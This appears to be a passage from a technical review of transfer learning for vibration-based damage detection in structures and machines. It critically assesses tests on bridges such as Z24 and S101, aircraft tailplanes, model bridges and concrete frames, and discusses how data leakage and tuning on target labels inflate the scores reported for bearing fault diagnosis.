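The eight aircraft were steel, aluminium, brass or part composite, with wingspans of 1 or 2 m, and some had winglets or dummy engines. Added masses simulated damage to the wing, tailplane or fuselage. Hughes and colleagues used the first two natural frequencies and NCA for 56 transfers between the aircraft. Most transfers detected the masses, missing few, but often located them incorrectly.

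They scored similarity on layout, scale, material stiffness and density. With equal weights, this score had almost no correlation with accuracy. They then searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation on the same 56 results. The weights for layout and material stiffness fell to zero, leaving scale and density.

The correlation after this search does not show that the score would work on a ninth aircraft, because the weights had already been fitted to the transfer results. The similarity between two aircraft is the same in both directions, so the 56 transfers provide at most 28 different similarity values. The fitting procedure also favoured curves on which accuracy rises with similarity, so their upward slope partly reflects that assumption. A better test would have been to leave out one aircraft at a time, choose the weights on the other seven, and predict the transfers to the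 one left out.

The comparison in step 5 was weak. Hughes and colleagues valued each outcome as follows:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct | +5 |
| False alarm | −10 |
| Missed damage | −50 |
| Damage in the wrong place | −5 |

They assumed that, without transfer, the owner would guess at random among the four labels. If the four conditions are equally common, 200 guesses are worth −2,375. Every transfer looked worthwhile against that figure, so they concluded that the population had no negative transfer.

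An owner without a classifier would not guess at random, and most readings from a working structure are healthy. Suppose 95% of the 200 readings are healthy. The policy of always answering "undamaged" is then right 190 times and misses damage 10 times:

190 × 5 − 10 × 50 = +450

Random guessing on the same readings scores −1,325, and a perfect classifier scores +1,000. A transferred classifier that correctly identified all the damage would beat always answering "undamaged" only if its false-alarm rate were below about 19%. If 99.9% of readings were healthy, that rate would have to be below about 0.4%. Step 5 allows any comparison, so an owner can replace random guessing with the novelty detector, which is the fairer baseline.

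An earlier study, *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (2023), used the average MAC as the similarity score for 380 transfers among 20 simulated structures. Transfer had positive expected value when the score was above 0.76. That limit also came from a weak comparison, which assumed that, without transfer, a third of predictions would be correct, a third false alarms and a third missed damage, so 0.76 is not suitable as a general pass mark.

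Both studies needed many labelled structures. A set of *n* labelled structures gives *n*(*n* − 1) transfers to learn from, which is 380 for 20 structures but only 6 for 3. An owner with three damaged bridges on record could not fit useful curves and would have to rely on the physical comparison of mode shapes.

### Using several sources

If no single source is close enough, an engineer can combine several and give the closer ones more weight. Zhang and Liang (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework*, did this with simulated earthquake records. The sources were the storeys of a three-storey building, and the target was the ground storey of a five-storey one. They weighted each source by how close its relative height in the building was to the target's, giving weights of 0.97, 0.69 and 0.33, and then trained an adversarial network. A network trained on the sources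 alone scored 90% on them but was close to useless on the target. The weighted, adapted network scored 72% on the target and 81% on the sources.

The paper does not report results with equal weights, so the gain may come from the adversarial training rather than the weighting. The network also had 5,400 unlabelled target records covering every level of damage. A real building would have far fewer records, perhaps including only one strong earthquake.

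Another approach is to search for the weights automatically. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian-Optimized Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment*, chose the weights that gave the highest accuracy on the target, and described the method as needing no target labels. But calculating accuracy requires labels, and they do not describe a substitute for it, so an engineer with an unlabelled target could not repeat the search as described. Weights based on physical similarity, or tuned on transfers between labelled sources, do not require target labels.

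A third possibility is to train one classifier on many structures and include their design data among its inputs, so that it can learn how the signs of damage vary with the design. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on simulations of 100 concrete frames with three to seven storeys, and tested it on frames not used in training. Adding dimensions and material properties to the vibration features improved the results. Adding modal properties made little further difference in simulation but helped substantially in tests on a physical structure on a shaking table, so ranking features by simulation alone would have undervalued these properties.

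### Building intermediate structures

An engineer can also fill the gap between source and target with a series of computer models that change gradually from one to the other. Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) pass labels along this chain in *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*. They train a classifier on the source and use it to label the first model's readings, then train a new classifier on those labelled readings to label the second model's, and so on to the target.

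Transferring through intermediate models in small steps helps because each structure's damage groups stay close to the matching groups on the one before. Suppose type A damage shifts the source's features in one direction, and type B shifts them in a direction 120° counterclockwise from it. On the target, both directions are rotated 100° counterclockwise. Type A damage on the target is then only 20° from type B on the source, so a classifier transferred directly labels it B. With four evenly spaced models in between, the directions rotate only 20° at each step, so type A damage on each structure is closest to type A on the one before.

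Dardeno and colleagues first simulated a two-span and a three-span bridge. They created the third span by adding a second pier and moving it along the deck while increasing its stiffness and mass from zero to their full values, which gave 16 intermediate models. The task was to tell a healthy deck from a damaged one using 15 natural frequencies. They compared a plain linear classifier with one that uses a geodesic flow kernel, a similarity measure that interpolates between the main directions in which the two data sets vary.

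| Intermediate models | Linear classifier | Geodesic flow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 47% |
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 2 | 57% | 95% |
| 3 | 74% | 99% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 100% |

With direct transfer, the linear classifier scored 44% by classifying every target reading as healthy, so it missed all the damage. For one, two and three models, Dardeno and colleagues used the target's labels to pick the best chain from a random selection, so those rows show the best that a short chain could do. The full chain did not have to be selected this way.

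In their second test, the source and target were both physical structures. The "bridge" was a 1 m aluminium deck on three columns. The "aeroplane" was the same design with a fuselage bolted across the deck and the middle column moved. They built 500 finite-element models, including models of the two structures and gradual changes between them. They classified each structure as healthy, slotted in the deck or slotted in a column, and ran the transfer separately for each of seven sensors.

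Direct transfer with the geodesic flow kernel scored 61–67%, depending on the sensor. Transfer through a chain of four well-spaced models scored 100% at six sensors and 36% at the seventh. Adding a fifth model near the middle of the chain cut the scores to between 36% and 52%. The structure's response changed abruptly in that region, possibly because modes swapped order, and label errors there carried over to every later step. With all 500 models, every sensor scored 100%.

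An engineer can look for such trouble spots without damage labels. Dardeno and colleagues plotted how closely the main direction of variation in each model's data matched that of the next model. A sharp drop in the match marked a place where the chain needed smaller steps or a detour. They deliberately included the harmful fifth model to check that the plot gave a useful warning.

The physical test was easier than its name suggests because the two structures had the same deck, columns and damage. The 50 readings in each class were also noisy copies of measurements from a few hammer blows. The last model in the chain represented the aeroplane itself, so an engineer could simulate damage on it and train a classifier directly on the labelled simulations. Dardeno and colleagues do not compare the chain with this simpler method.

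The final step of the chain also used unlabelled readings from the damaged target. Dardeno and colleagues leave targets with only healthy data to future work, so the method cannot yet provide a tested damage classifier on the first day of monitoring.

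## What tests on bridges, aircraft parts and buildings have shown

Physical tests of transferred detectors differ mainly in what happened to the target structure. Researchers have cut a hole in an aircraft tail, lowered a bridge pier, attached weights to a model deck and shaken a concrete frame until it cracked. In one well-known test, the target went through only a repair and winter weather, so the test could not measure missed detections.

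### Six half-tailplanes

Bull, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *On the transfer of damage detectors between structures*, took three tailplanes (the small horizontal wings at the back of an aircraft) from Piper PA-28 light aircraft, two of one model and one of a longer model, and cut each in half. They removed a rectangle of skin from one half of the longer tailplane, a fault they call fairly large. They shook each half and measured its movement at 180 points or more with a scanning laser.

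They used a novelty detector, so the other tailplanes contributed only healthy readings. For each half, the team took 70 measurements of the response between about 57 and 82 Hz, a range in which the healthy halves behaved alike. Transfer component analysis (TCA) reduced these to two features in which healthy readings from two tailplanes matched. The team set the alarm threshold to enclose 95% of the healthy training readings.

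A detector trained only on healthy readings from the longer tailplane caught 13% of the damaged readings, and a more flexible version caught none. After the team added healthy readings from either of the shorter tailplanes, the detector caught all the damaged readings, with at most one false alarm. The paper reports this as an 87% increase, meaning 87 percentage points.

Bull and colleagues generated all 100 damaged readings from one vibration test of one damaged half, by random sampling from the estimated measurement error. Catching all 100 is therefore one success in one trial. A detector that caught only 5% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of that result.

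The damaged half was also on the opposite side of the aircraft from the healthy half used for training, and the team gives no readings from it before the cut. Some of the alarm could therefore reflect an ordinary difference between left and right. The shorter tailplanes are a partial control, since the detector raised only one false alarm on their opposite halves, even though the two halves of one of them differed in mass by 9%. Gardner, Bull and Gosliga (2022) later transferred damage locations between the wings of different aircraft in *A population-based SHM methodology for heterogeneous structures*.

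### Z24, S101 and KW51

Three full-size bridges recur in this literature, and only two of them were damaged.

| Bridge | Type | What happened | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z24, Switzerland | Three-span concrete road bridge | Researchers lowered a pier, ruptured tendons and caused other damage in 1998 | Real and deliberate |
| S101, Austria | Three-span concrete road bridge | Researchers lowered a pier and cut tendons in December 2008 | Real and deliberate |
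| KW51, Belgium | Steel railway bridge | Engineers strengthened its diagonal members in 2019, and it went through frost | None |

The Z24 and S101 bridges are an unusually good pair for testing transfer. Both date from the 1960s, their main spans are 30 and 32 m, and researchers damaged them in similar ways. Giglioni, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of domain adaptation techniques for bridge damage detection*, trained a classifier on Z24 and tested it on S101. Its inputs were the first two natural frequencies, which belong to a bending mode and a twisting mode on both bridges. The classifier gave each S101 reading the label of the closest Z24 reading.

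A damage classifier transferred from one bridge to another was right 49% of the time without adaptation. After normal condition alignment (NCA), it was right 96% of the time when telling healthy from damaged, and 88% when it also had to tell a lowered pier from ruptured tendons. Giglioni and colleagues report gains of 3.3% and 17% over using S101 data alone. This is the clearest published case of damage labels transferring between real bridges, and the alignment needed no damaged readings from the target bridge.

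The result is weaker evidence about false alarms. S101 had one day of healthy monitoring followed by three days of damage, in weather that stayed near freezing. The classifier raised no false alarms, but its healthy test readings came from the same day as the data used for alignment. If the readings were spread evenly over the four days, a classifier that always answered "damaged" would be 75% accurate.

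The short record also affects the measured sensitivity to damage, because NCA stretches the scatter of that single day to match the scatter over Z24's eight months, which included a winter. As an invented example, if the standard deviation were 0.02 Hz for S101 and 0.10 Hz for Z24, a 0.10 Hz drop on S101 would become a 0.50 Hz drop on Z24's scale. A longer healthy record from S101 would have had more scatter, so the same damage would have been closer to the healthy readings after scaling.

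The tendon label also needs careful interpretation. The tendon ruptures barely changed Z24's first natural frequency, one of the classifier's two features. They came after weeks of other damage to the bridge, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the condition left by the earlier tests rather than the ruptures.

Poole and colleagues tried a harder pairing in 2022, between Z24 and KW51. They matched the first and third frequencies of Z24 with the tenth and twelfth of KW51, because those modes bend the deck in similar patterns. They then worked in three steps:

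1. Align KW51's readings from after the repair with those from before it, using the first 200 of each, because the repair had raised the frequencies.
2. Align KW51 with Z24, using equal numbers of readings from above and below freezing. They used the variant of NCA that also matches correlations.
3. Sort all the readings into three groups without using labels, on the expectation that the groups would be mild weather, frost and Z24's damage.

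No KW51 reading fell into the damage group, although some lay on its edge. Poole and colleagues suggest that Z24's damage could therefore help to set KW51's alarm threshold. But KW51 had no damage, as they acknowledge, so a detector that always reported "healthy" would have done equally well.

The pairing also meant leaving out Z24's second frequency, which responds most to damage, because no KW51 mode resembled it closely. With the remaining two frequencies, some of Z24's healthy readings fell into the damage group. Less similar bridges share fewer features, and those features may not be the ones that reveal damage.

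Other studies replace one or both bridges with simulations. *Transfer Learning to Enhance the Damage Detection Performance in Bridges* trained classifiers on finite-element data and tested them on real measurements from Z24. Giglioni, Poole and Venanzi (2024), in *An application of domain adaptation for population-based structural health monitoring*, transferred labels between finite-element models of Z24 and S101, so both the bridges and the damage were simulated.

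### One model bridge in four arrangements

Giglioni, Poole and colleagues (2025) built a 3 m aluminium bridge deck on movable piers to compare many transfers under controlled conditions (*Transfer learning in bridge monitoring*). Three arrangements (B1, B2 and B4) had three spans of different lengths, and the fourth (B3) had two spans. The team cooled B2 to −5°C and B4 to −15°C in a climate chamber.

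Most of the damage was pseudo-damage, as it was on the helicopter blades and model aircraft. The team placed a mass of 64 g or 21.6 g on a main or side span of a deck weighing about 30 kg. They also locked some of the bearings, which is closer to a fault that real bridges develop. Each test used four natural frequencies and one kind of damage. They applied NCA, then joint distribution adaptation, which used unlabelled readings from the damaged target. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled the target's readings.

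Giglioni and colleagues publish the detection rate for all 76 transfers. One entry is probably a misprint, because it pairs a detection rate of zero with a high overall score. The averages in the table therefore use only the other 75.

| Pseudo-damage | Transfers | Average share detected | Transfers that detected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 g on a main span | 23 | 93% | 0 |
| 21.6 g on a main span | 12 | 85% | 0 |
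| 64 g on a side span | 24 | 54% | 9 |
| 21.6 g on a side span | 12 | 61% | 4 |
| Locked bearing at an end pier | 2 | 10% | 1 |
| Locked bearing at an inner pier | 2 | 74% | 0 |

Detectors transferred well for damage to the main span, but often did not transfer at all for damage to the side span. Giglioni and colleagues explain that a mass on the short side span has less effect on the chosen frequencies. On the six transfers that tested both side-span masses, however, the detector caught the heavier one 32% of the time and the lighter one 61% of the time, although the heavier one should be easier to find. Small samples are a likely cause, since each damaged state had only 5 to 10 readings of about 20 seconds, recorded one after another in a single run.

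The headline score hides these failures. Giglioni and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.8. The F1 score for a class is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of that class the detector finds, and precision is the share of its labels for that class that are right. They average the scores for healthy and damaged readings. B1 had 36 healthy readings and 5 with the light mass on the edge of the side span. A detector that calls all 41 healthy scores 0 on the damaged class and 0.94 on the healthy class, for an average of 0.47. That is the published score for the transfer from B2 to B1, which found none of the damage.

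In the opposite direction, from B1 to B2, the detector found all the damage and scored 0.83. The study's main comparison averages the two directions, giving the pair 0.65. Results for B1 and B4 differed by direction in the same way. B1's healthy readings all came from room temperature, while those of B2 and B4 also covered cold weather and a wet deck. Training on the more varied healthy readings probably made a classifier more likely to treat a small change as harmless.

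These results complicate the advice to choose a source by the modal assurance criterion (MAC). The average MAC was 0.77 to 0.85 for pairs of three-span arrangements and 0.27 to 0.37 for pairs that included the two-span B3. Yet for the 64 g masses, the classifier detected 86% of the damage in pairs with B3 and 60% in the three-span pairs, with similar false-alarm rates of about 3% and 2%. In the simulations where the MAC predicted success, the classifier had to locate a crack. Here it only had to separate healthy readings from one kind of damage, which may depend less on how closely the modes correspond.

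More detailed diagnosis worked less often. In three transfers that the study shows in detail, the classifier distinguished main-span masses from side-span masses with F1 scores of 0.98, 0.86 and 0.77. It did worse than chance at locating the lighter masses and at distinguishing a mass on the deck's centre line from one at its edge.

Giglioni and colleagues also trained on several arrangements at once in four cases where a single source had done poorly, and each time the score rose above that source's score. In two of the four, the combined sources only matched the better single source. Combining still helps an engineer who has no target labels and cannot tell which single source is better.

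False alarms averaged about 2% of readings across all the transfers. At one reading a day, that would mean about eight false alarms a year, and the detector would lose money at the costs used earlier. The healthy samples, of 20 to 321 readings, were also far too small to confirm a false-alarm rate low enough for service. The study's design is useful because it repeats the same damage on every arrangement and reports each transfer separately. However, all four arrangements used the same deck, so they differed less than four bridges would. In 2025, Poole and colleagues tested labelling by inspection on three bridges, also in a laboratory.

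### A concrete frame on a shaking table

Liang and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on their 100 simulated frames and applied them, without adapting them to the target, to a half-scale, four-storey concrete frame on a shaking table. Other researchers had shaken the frame with a recorded earthquake at increasing strength until it was severely damaged. Between earthquakes, they shook it gently with random noise. The classifiers compared the movement of the ground and roof in those gentle tests with their movement in a test of the undamaged frame.

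The damage was real, but only one frame was tested, in three conditions: undamaged, moderately damaged and severely damaged. The 57 test samples are 30-second pieces of three recordings, one per condition. With vibration features alone, the six classifiers averaged 59% accuracy. They mistook most samples of moderate damage for something milder, and averaging over the whole recording gave the moderately damaged frame the label "undamaged". Adding the frame's dimensions, materials and healthy natural frequencies raised accuracy to 76% and made the averaged label correct for all three conditions, but only 51% of the individual samples of moderate damage were labelled correctly.

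The classifiers ranked differently on the physical frame than in simulation. The table gives each classifier's accuracy with all the building data included.

| Classifier | Simulated frames not used in training | Shaking-table frame |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.79 | 0.77 |
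| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The two best classifiers in simulation were the two worst on the frame. An engineer choosing by simulated accuracy would have picked the support vector machine and got 0.68 on the frame. A test on one frame cannot show which classifier is best for the next building, but it shows that a good score on unseen simulated buildings is a poor guide to accuracy on a real one.

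Liang and colleagues also simulated the recovery of a town of 80 buildings after a strong earthquake. In the simulation, automatic damage labels reduced the loss of function by about 10%. The labels had the error rates measured on simulated frames, and the team assumed that automatic labelling takes a tenth of the time of a manual inspection. They present this result as an illustration and describe the shaking-table test as an initial demonstration, not a full validation.

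### Working bridges and passing vehicles

Trials that transfer a detector between structures in service have better data on weather and traffic but much worse data on damage. Tomassini and colleagues, for example, had a week of real readings from the Méndez-Núñez Bridge but only simulated damage.

*Stochastic transfer learning strategy for monitoring twin concrete bridges* (2025) uses a year of measured frequencies from each of two prestressed concrete bridges that stand side by side over the Itacaiúnas River in Brazil. The newer bridge has excessive deflections and potential cracks. Nobody caused this damage for a test, so the case is closer to what an owner would face. The bridges also share the same climate, which removes one source of mismatch. However, an inspector would need to confirm the potential cracks, and without that confirmation it is hard to score an alarm on the newer bridge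 as right or wrong.

Qian, Lin and colleagues, in *Generalized Damage Diagnostics of Two Miter Gates Through Domain Adaptation*, propose transferring damage diagnosis between two miter gates, the paired doors of a navigation lock. They prefer using data from a well-documented gate because corrosion and fatigue cracks are hard to simulate.

Sensors on a passing vehicle can survey many bridges without equipment on any of them. The recorded vibration also depends on the vehicle and its speed, so a classifier must work despite changes in these as well as in the bridge. Zhang and Liang's review lists three such studies. Two, by Ghiasi and colleagues, concern railway track, and the third, by Liu and colleagues, used adversarial training to transfer between highway bridges. Zhang and Liang mention no confirmed damage on a full-size bridge in any of the three entries, so their review gives no missed-detection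 rate for this kind of monitoring.

### How many tests used real damage on a full-size structure

The same review, by Zhang and Liang, allows a rough count of studies of damage in full-size structures. It covers 68 vibration studies published up to October 2025 and lists them in two tables, with a few words on the structure each study tested. The tables have 67 rows, one of which is for another review. The count includes a row if its description names a full-size structure and either mentions damage or names a bridge that researchers are known to have damaged.

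Six rows (9%) qualify. Figueiredo, Tronci and Soleimani-Babakamali, each with colleagues, tested on Z24. Martakis and colleagues tested on real concrete buildings under shaking. Two studies by Xiao and colleagues used real bridges with several kinds of damage. Three more studies by Xiao and colleagues involve real or multiple bridges but have no damage listed in their entries. Including them would raise the count to nine (13%).

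The count is based on descriptions only a few words long, so it could be too high or too low. Some entries do not show which structure was the source and which the target, and others are too vague to classify. The count also omits work outside the tables, including the transfer from Z24 to S101. A few errors would not change the overall pattern, though, because most of the rows describe laboratory specimens, simulations or structures with no stated damage.

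The six studies also amount to fewer than six independent tests, because three of them use the Z24 bridge. Zhang and Liang classify three of the six, by Figueiredo, Martakis and Soleimani-Babakamali, as transfers from simulation to reality. That leaves at most three of the 24 rows their review classifies as transfers between different structures in which a classifier could have learned about one physical structure from damage on another.

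### Which transfers the evidence supports

The tests also differ in what the engineer had to know about the target before the classifier could work.

| Target | Physical targets | Damage on the target | Did adaptation use damaged target readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tailplane | 1 | Hole cut in the skin | No |
| S101 bridge | 1 | Lowered pier, cut tendons | No |
| KW51 bridge | 1 | None | Not applicable |
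| Model bridge | 1 deck in 4 arrangements | Added masses, locked bearings | Yes, unlabelled |
| Concrete frame | 1 | Earthquake damage | No adaptation |

The tests that used no damaged readings from the target structure are closest to an owner's situation on the first day of monitoring. They support detecting large changes, such as a lowered pier on S101, when the target closely resembles the source. The main evidence for identifying the type of damage from another real bridge's labels is the 88% result on S101, though the tendon label is in doubt. The concrete frame results support grading earthquake damage as absent or severe, but grading it as moderate is much less reliable.

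Similarity between structures helps, but the tests do not show how much is enough. Z24 and S101 match in type, size and damage, and the transfer worked. Z24 and KW51 match in few respects, but KW51 had no damage on which to test detection. On the model bridge, the pairs with the least similar mode shapes did better than the others. Separating these effects requires a set of real targets with different degrees of similarity, all with known damage, and the bridges in the table above provide one.

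The choice of features can also make a method look better in a test than it would in practice. Giglioni and colleagues chose the two frequencies for the Z24 and S101 transfer partly because those frequencies separated healthy from damaged states. If they used S101's damaged readings to judge this, an engineer whose target structure is still healthy could not have made the choice the same way. Bull and colleagues avoided the problem by using data from the two undamaged tailplanes to choose their frequency range.

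Most of these papers report results for one target, so it is unclear how many other pairs would have failed. Only the 2025 model-bridge study reports detection and false-alarm rates for every pair in both directions. Of its 75 usable transfers, 14 detected none of the damage, which the average score of 0.8 does not show.

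## Why fault diagnosis scores for machines are often too high

Published accuracy in diagnosing faults in rotating machines is often above 99%, higher than in most transfers between bridges. Much of the difference comes from how researchers divide their data. In many studies, the training and test sets contain recordings of the same physical parts, so a classifier can score well by recognising the part instead of the fault.

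### Bearings and their faults

Most of this research concerns rolling bearings. Balls or rollers run between an inner ring on the shaft and an outer ring in the housing, and a cage keeps them apart. A pit in either ring causes a small impact each time a ball passes over it. If a bearing has *n* balls of diameter *d*, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, and the shaft turns *f* times a second, the impacts per second are roughly

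outer ring: ½*nf*(1 − *d*/*D*)  inner ring: ½*nf*(1 + *d*/*D*)

In a bearing with ten balls, *d*/*D* = 0.2 and a shaft speed of 30 turns a second, a pit in the outer ring causes 120 impacts a second and a pit in the inner ring causes 180. Each impact makes the housing vibrate at a much higher frequency. Engineers therefore compute the signal's envelope, which is the outline of this vibration, and look for the impact rate in the envelope's spectrum. They can calculate these rates for a machine that has never failed, which gives them a better starting point than they have with most bridges.

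Bearings are also small and cheap enough for researchers to damage deliberately, by cutting pits into them or overloading them until they fail. In one experiment used in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, a bearing lasted about 17 minutes before a fault triggered the automatic shutdown. Machines in service are more like bridges, because new machines and those whose owners replace parts early have only records of healthy operation.

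The public datasets contain many recordings but few bearings. Vieira and colleagues used these four:

| Dataset | Bearings used | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve University | 20 | 144 |
| Paderborn University | 17 | 1,360 |
| University of Ottawa | 20 | 60 |
| HUST | 33 | 99 |

Researchers then cut the recordings into short windows and treat each window as a sample. *ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of adaptation methods, includes 10,916 windows from the Paderborn rig.

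### A new load, a new bearing or a new machine

Papers on machine faults use "domain" for several kinds of difference. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) lists differences between operating conditions, between units of a fleet, between laboratory and field data, and between simulated and real data. A "cross-domain" result may therefore come from a single motor run at different speeds. The data split shows which difference the researchers tested.

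| How the data are split | What training and test data share | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| By segment | The same recording | Recognising the rest of a recording |
| By repetition | Bearing, load and speed | Recognising a repeat of a recording |
| By operating condition | Bearing | Diagnosing the same bearing at a new load or speed |
| By bearing | Machine | Diagnosing a new bearing in the same machine |
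| By machine | No physical part | Diagnosing a new machine |

Vieira and colleagues argue that the split should match the intended use. They recommend keeping all recordings of a bearing on one side of the split, because maintenance crews replace damaged bearings and the detector must then monitor bearings it did not train on. A split by operating condition would be fair if the detector only ever monitored the bearings it trained on. Moving a detector from one bridge to another corresponds to the last row.

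The first three splits all cause data leakage, because the test data share something with the training data that data in real use will not. In the Case Western and Paderborn data, each faulty bearing has only one kind of fault, so a classifier can identify the fault just by recognising the bearing.

### Beating the best possible score

Vieira and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on invented data, where they could calculate the highest accuracy that any honest classifier can reach. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Every sample had 51 features:

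- Three fault features, which average 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one.
- 48 identity features, one per bearing. A bearing's own feature averages 8 and the other 47 average 0.

All the features had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Identity features carry no information about faults in a bearing the classifier has never met. The best rule for a new bearing averages the three fault features and reports a fault when the average exceeds 0.75. Averaging three features cuts the noise to 1/√3, so the accuracy is

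Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) = 90.3%

Two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a small decision tree, could both exceed 90.3% on new samples from the training bearings, which is possible only by using the identity features.

The leak also reversed the ranking of the two classifiers. Logistic regression scored higher on the leaked test because it can give a weight to every identity feature at once, which let it memorise many bearings. The tree could memorise fewer because it was limited to three successive splits, but it was more accurate on new bearings once the training set had at least four bearings.

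### Testing one trained model in several ways

Earlier studies had found that accuracy falls from near 100% to about 40–60% when the training and test data are split more strictly. But Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out that holding some bearings back for testing leaves fewer for training, so the lower score could come from a poorer training set. They ruled out this explanation by training each model once and changing only the test data.

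The table gives the AUROC, averaged over fault types, of a neural network that reads the frequency spectrum. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings only | 90% | 61% | 64% |
| Includes training bearings in another condition | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| Includes repeat recordings of training bearings | not tested | 100% | not tested |
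| Includes unused parts of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Paderborn network is nearly perfect on a repeat recording but little better than guessing on a new bearing. Each Case Western network trained on only three recordings, one for each type of fault, yet scored almost perfectly on the same three bearings at other loads.

The effect is smaller in the Ottawa data. The researchers recorded every bearing when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is healthy. The score also rises less because only some of the test recordings in the second row came from bearings used in training.

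Leakage also made the worse input look better. On Paderborn bearings not used in training, a network scored 77% with the envelope spectrum and 61% with the ordinary spectrum. When the data were split by operating condition instead, the ordinary spectrum scored higher, with 92% against 88%.

These experiments used fixed, untuned settings. In a separate evaluation, Vieira and colleagues tuned each method and tested it on new bearings over 100 splits. The best scores were 93% for Ottawa, 85% for Case Western, 81% for HUST and 80% for Paderborn. On Case Western and HUST, the best method was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) using hand-computed features, not a neural network. Adding bearings to the training set improved results on all four datasets, and on Ottawa it did so even with the same number of training samples.

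An average AUROC of 80–93% still leaves many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 90% of each fault, the best classifiers gave these false-alarm rates, measured on recordings without that fault:

| Fault | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ring | 7% | 24% | 27% |
| Outer ring | 8% | 60% | 42% |
| Ball | 9% | not tested | 35% |
| Cage | 46% | not tested | not tested |

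The cost example for bridges needed about 0.001% a day.

The original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% accuracy even with separate bearings for training and testing, and a few later studies also report strong results with that split. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

### How common the problem is

Vieira and colleagues cite two earlier reviews. One covered work from 2008 to 2020 and found that 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. The other examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously.

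They then checked 18 papers from 2025 themselves. They picked ten at random from suitable papers in one leading journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and took the other eight from elsewhere. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All 17 that described their split reported scores above 97%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small and covers only papers that train and test within one dataset, so it can't be used to estimate the share of bad splits in research on transfer between machines.

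Splitting by bearing does not remove every leak. The Case Western data have only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor, so the training and test sets can have at most one each. A sensor can also pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing. Scaling features with statistics from the whole dataset, or choosing features before the split, also leaks information from the test set into training. For industrial data without bearing records, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor or, better, by group of nearby sensors or by whole machine.

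Scores also depend on the kind of fault. The Paderborn team made some bearing faults artificially and produced others by accelerated wear. Classifiers trained on the artificial faults did poorly on the worn bearings. This supports the concern about pseudo-damage on bridges, since even real pits in real bearings were a poor substitute for wear.

### Tuning on the target's labels

A researcher who moves a classifier to a new machine avoids the leaks described so far, but may introduce another when choosing the adaptation method's settings, such as the strength of the alignment and the number of training rounds. If the researcher tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the target's labels, they have used those labels to build the classifier. An owner without target labels cannot choose settings this way.

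Suppose 100 combinations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher tests each on 50 independent labelled readings. The best of the 100 will score about 93% by luck alone, assuming their errors are unrelated. Real combinations make similar errors, so the gain from luck is smaller. They also differ in quality, and the researcher can use the labels to find the better ones.

Ragab and colleagues looked up how the authors of 11 adaptation methods had chosen their settings. Their table marks six methods as tuned on target labels, although their text counts five. Three more papers did not explain the choice. They then tuned all 11 methods themselves in four ways, trying 100 combinations for each method. These are the results for machine faults, averaged over the methods:

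| Basis for choosing the settings | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Error on held-out source data | 77.8 |
| Source error, with more weight on source data that resemble the target | 81.0 |
| Error on five labelled target samples per class | 79.8 |
| Error on a large labelled target set | 83.8 |

Not having target labels lowered scores by 3 to 6 points on average, but individual methods could lose much more. One method scored 81.7 when tuned on target labels and 52.6 when tuned on source error, far below the 72.5 of a network with no adaptation.

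These scores also overestimate how well a classifier would transfer between machines. The domains are four operating conditions on the Paderborn rig, and the Paderborn team recorded each bearing under all four, so the source and target probably contain the same bearings.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Several scores are used to estimate target accuracy from source labels and unlabelled target data. The simplest form of importance weighting is the weighted source error in the table above. Entropy measures how confident the classifier is about target readings. Circular validation adapts the classifier to the target and uses its predictions there as labels. It then adapts back to the source with those labels and checks the result against the true source labels.

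*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with true target accuracy on images, text, tables and brain signals, but not on machine data. A useful score should have a correlation close to 1 with accuracy.

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels, for comparison | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
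| MixVal, which tests consistency on mixtures of target samples | 0.34 |
| Entropy and two others | 0.06 or less |

Even the best two scores were unreliable for judging a single classifier, since a score near 1 went with a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. One of the "two others" is the refined form of importance weighting that did best on machine faults in the tests by Ragab and colleagues, so a score's success on one kind of data is a weak reason to trust it on another.

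Circular validation also cannot detect label switching. In the earlier example, the transferred classifier swapped midspan and quarter-span damage on the target bridge. Adapting back to the source swaps them again, which restores the correct source labels and gives a perfect score.

Results in medical imaging are similar. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models for 11 transfers between hospitals, patient groups or types of scan, and tested 13 scores for choosing among them without target labels. The candidates usually included a good model, but the one picked by the best score for each transfer was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best candidate. The loss would be larger in practice, because identifying the best score for each transfer required target labels. Combining several models or labelling a few target images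 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

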